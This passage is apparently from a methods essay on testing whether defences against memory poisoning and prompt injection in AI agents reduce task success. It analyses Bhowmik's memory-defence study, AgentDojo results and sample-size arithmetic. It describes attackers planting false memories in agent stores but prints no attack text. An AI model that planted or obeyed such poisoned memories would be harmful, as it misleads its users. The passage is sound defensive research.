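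Shihab and colleagues estimate that the test needs 10 to 100 times as many tasks. Sonnet's results differed on five of the 15 tasks. At that rate, the formula gives about 206 tasks for a 10-point margin, more than the retail set contains.

### Memory defences on five conversations

Some agents store facts from past conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker can plant false memories. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how four defences against this affect an agent's performance when nobody is attacking. Sanitisation looks for known attack phrases, and provenance checking blocks text that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to judge whether each turn of the conversation looks suspicious. The reranker uses a model to judge whether to trust each memory as the agent retrieves it.

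The test used five long conversations, each cut to 150 turns, with three runs per condition. The accuracy figures cover 200 questions whose answers appear in the conversations.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Extra tokens | Share blocked or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | includes zero | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | includes zero | 0% | 0% of turns |
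| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 0.4 to 9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to 3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 0.1 to 9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

Bhowmik concludes that the defences caused no detectable loss of accuracy, and correctly adds that this does not mean there was no loss. The reranker's interval rules out a loss of more than 2.6 points on questions like these about the same five conversations. It does not cover other conversations, because the bootstrap resampled questions within each conversation.

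For a claim about new conversations, there are only five independent units, so a two-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625. A one-sided non-inferiority test could reach 1/32, but only if the loss stayed below the margin in all five.

Provenance checking never blocked anything, so its true effect was zero. But chance differences in what the agent stored raised accuracy by 9.1 points in one conversation and, as the average implies, lowered it by 5.3 points in another. A defence that did nothing would therefore have failed to meet a 5-point margin.

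Bhowmik applies the same caution to apparent gains. Anomaly detection blocked the same three turns in every run, and each blocked turn changed the memories the agent stored afterwards. Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point improvement as a benefit because it may come from this different set of memories. An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker caused a 4.4-point drop, but the defended agent used a different model from the baseline, and changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

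#### Passing without being tested

A defence that never acts will pass any non-inferiority test with enough data. LoCoMo, the source of the conversations, does not record where a turn came from, so provenance checking could not have blocked anything. The result for provenance checking therefore does not measure how much it would reduce capability on data where it would be active. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when retrieval agents should call a verifier, avoids this problem with a rule, fixed in advance, that excludes any comparison in which the verifier never fired.

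The measure of success can also be too coarse to detect harm. Accuracy barely changed with the reranker, even though it withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a blind review of 50 dropped memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those omissions turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Weak agents can also pass because their success rate has little room to fall. A 10-point margin is meaningless for an agent that solves 5% of its tasks, since its success rate cannot drop by 10 points. For example, instructional prevention left Mistral-Nemo-12B's task success at 2.3% even though it often stopped the agent from acting. *ETA* had the same problem on another benchmark, where its agents solved only 26 to 30 of 155 tasks, so it scored the 692 required actions but still resampled whole tasks.

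### What the three studies may conclude

| Study | Independent units | Margin set in advance | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyazi and colleagues, Gemma-4 | 68 tasks | 10 points | No loss above 10 points on tasks like AgentDojo's |
| Shihab and colleagues | 15 tasks | 10 points | None about cost |
| Bhowmik, reranker | 5 conversations | none reported | No loss above about 3 points on questions about these conversations |

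The observed average change was close to zero in all three comparisons. Their conclusions differ because the comparisons had different numbers of independent units and different rates of disagreement between the two agents.

### Why papers proposing defences need this test

As calculated earlier, an ordinary significance test on 97 tasks at d = 0.2 misses a true loss of 5 points about four times out of five. A miss leaves a critic with nothing to publish, but it lets a developer report that the defence caused no significant loss. The developer could make a miss even more likely by using fewer tasks. A non-inferiority test removes that advantage, because fewer tasks widen the bound and make the defence more likely to fail the test.

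Three of the models trained with Meta SecAlign each solved one or two fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than their undefended versions. For a loss of two tasks, the upper bound on the true loss is 7.3 points if the two agents disagree on 10% of the tasks (d = 0.1) and 9.5 points if they disagree on 20% (d = 0.2). In either case, the results would support a claim that the loss is at most 10 points. They would support a 5-point claim only if the agents disagreed on about 3% of the tasks or fewer.

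Critics need a margin too, because a real loss can be too small to matter. An interval from 1 to 4 points shows that a defence causes some loss and that the loss is within a 5-point margin. Both sides could accept that result and disagree only about whether 5 points is the right margin.

Developers who claim that a defence improves safety without reducing task success have to show both a fall in attack success and non-inferiority in task success. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is only 64%. Raising the power of each to 90% increases that chance to 81%, but at d = 0.2 the non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin then needs about 685 tasks instead of 495.
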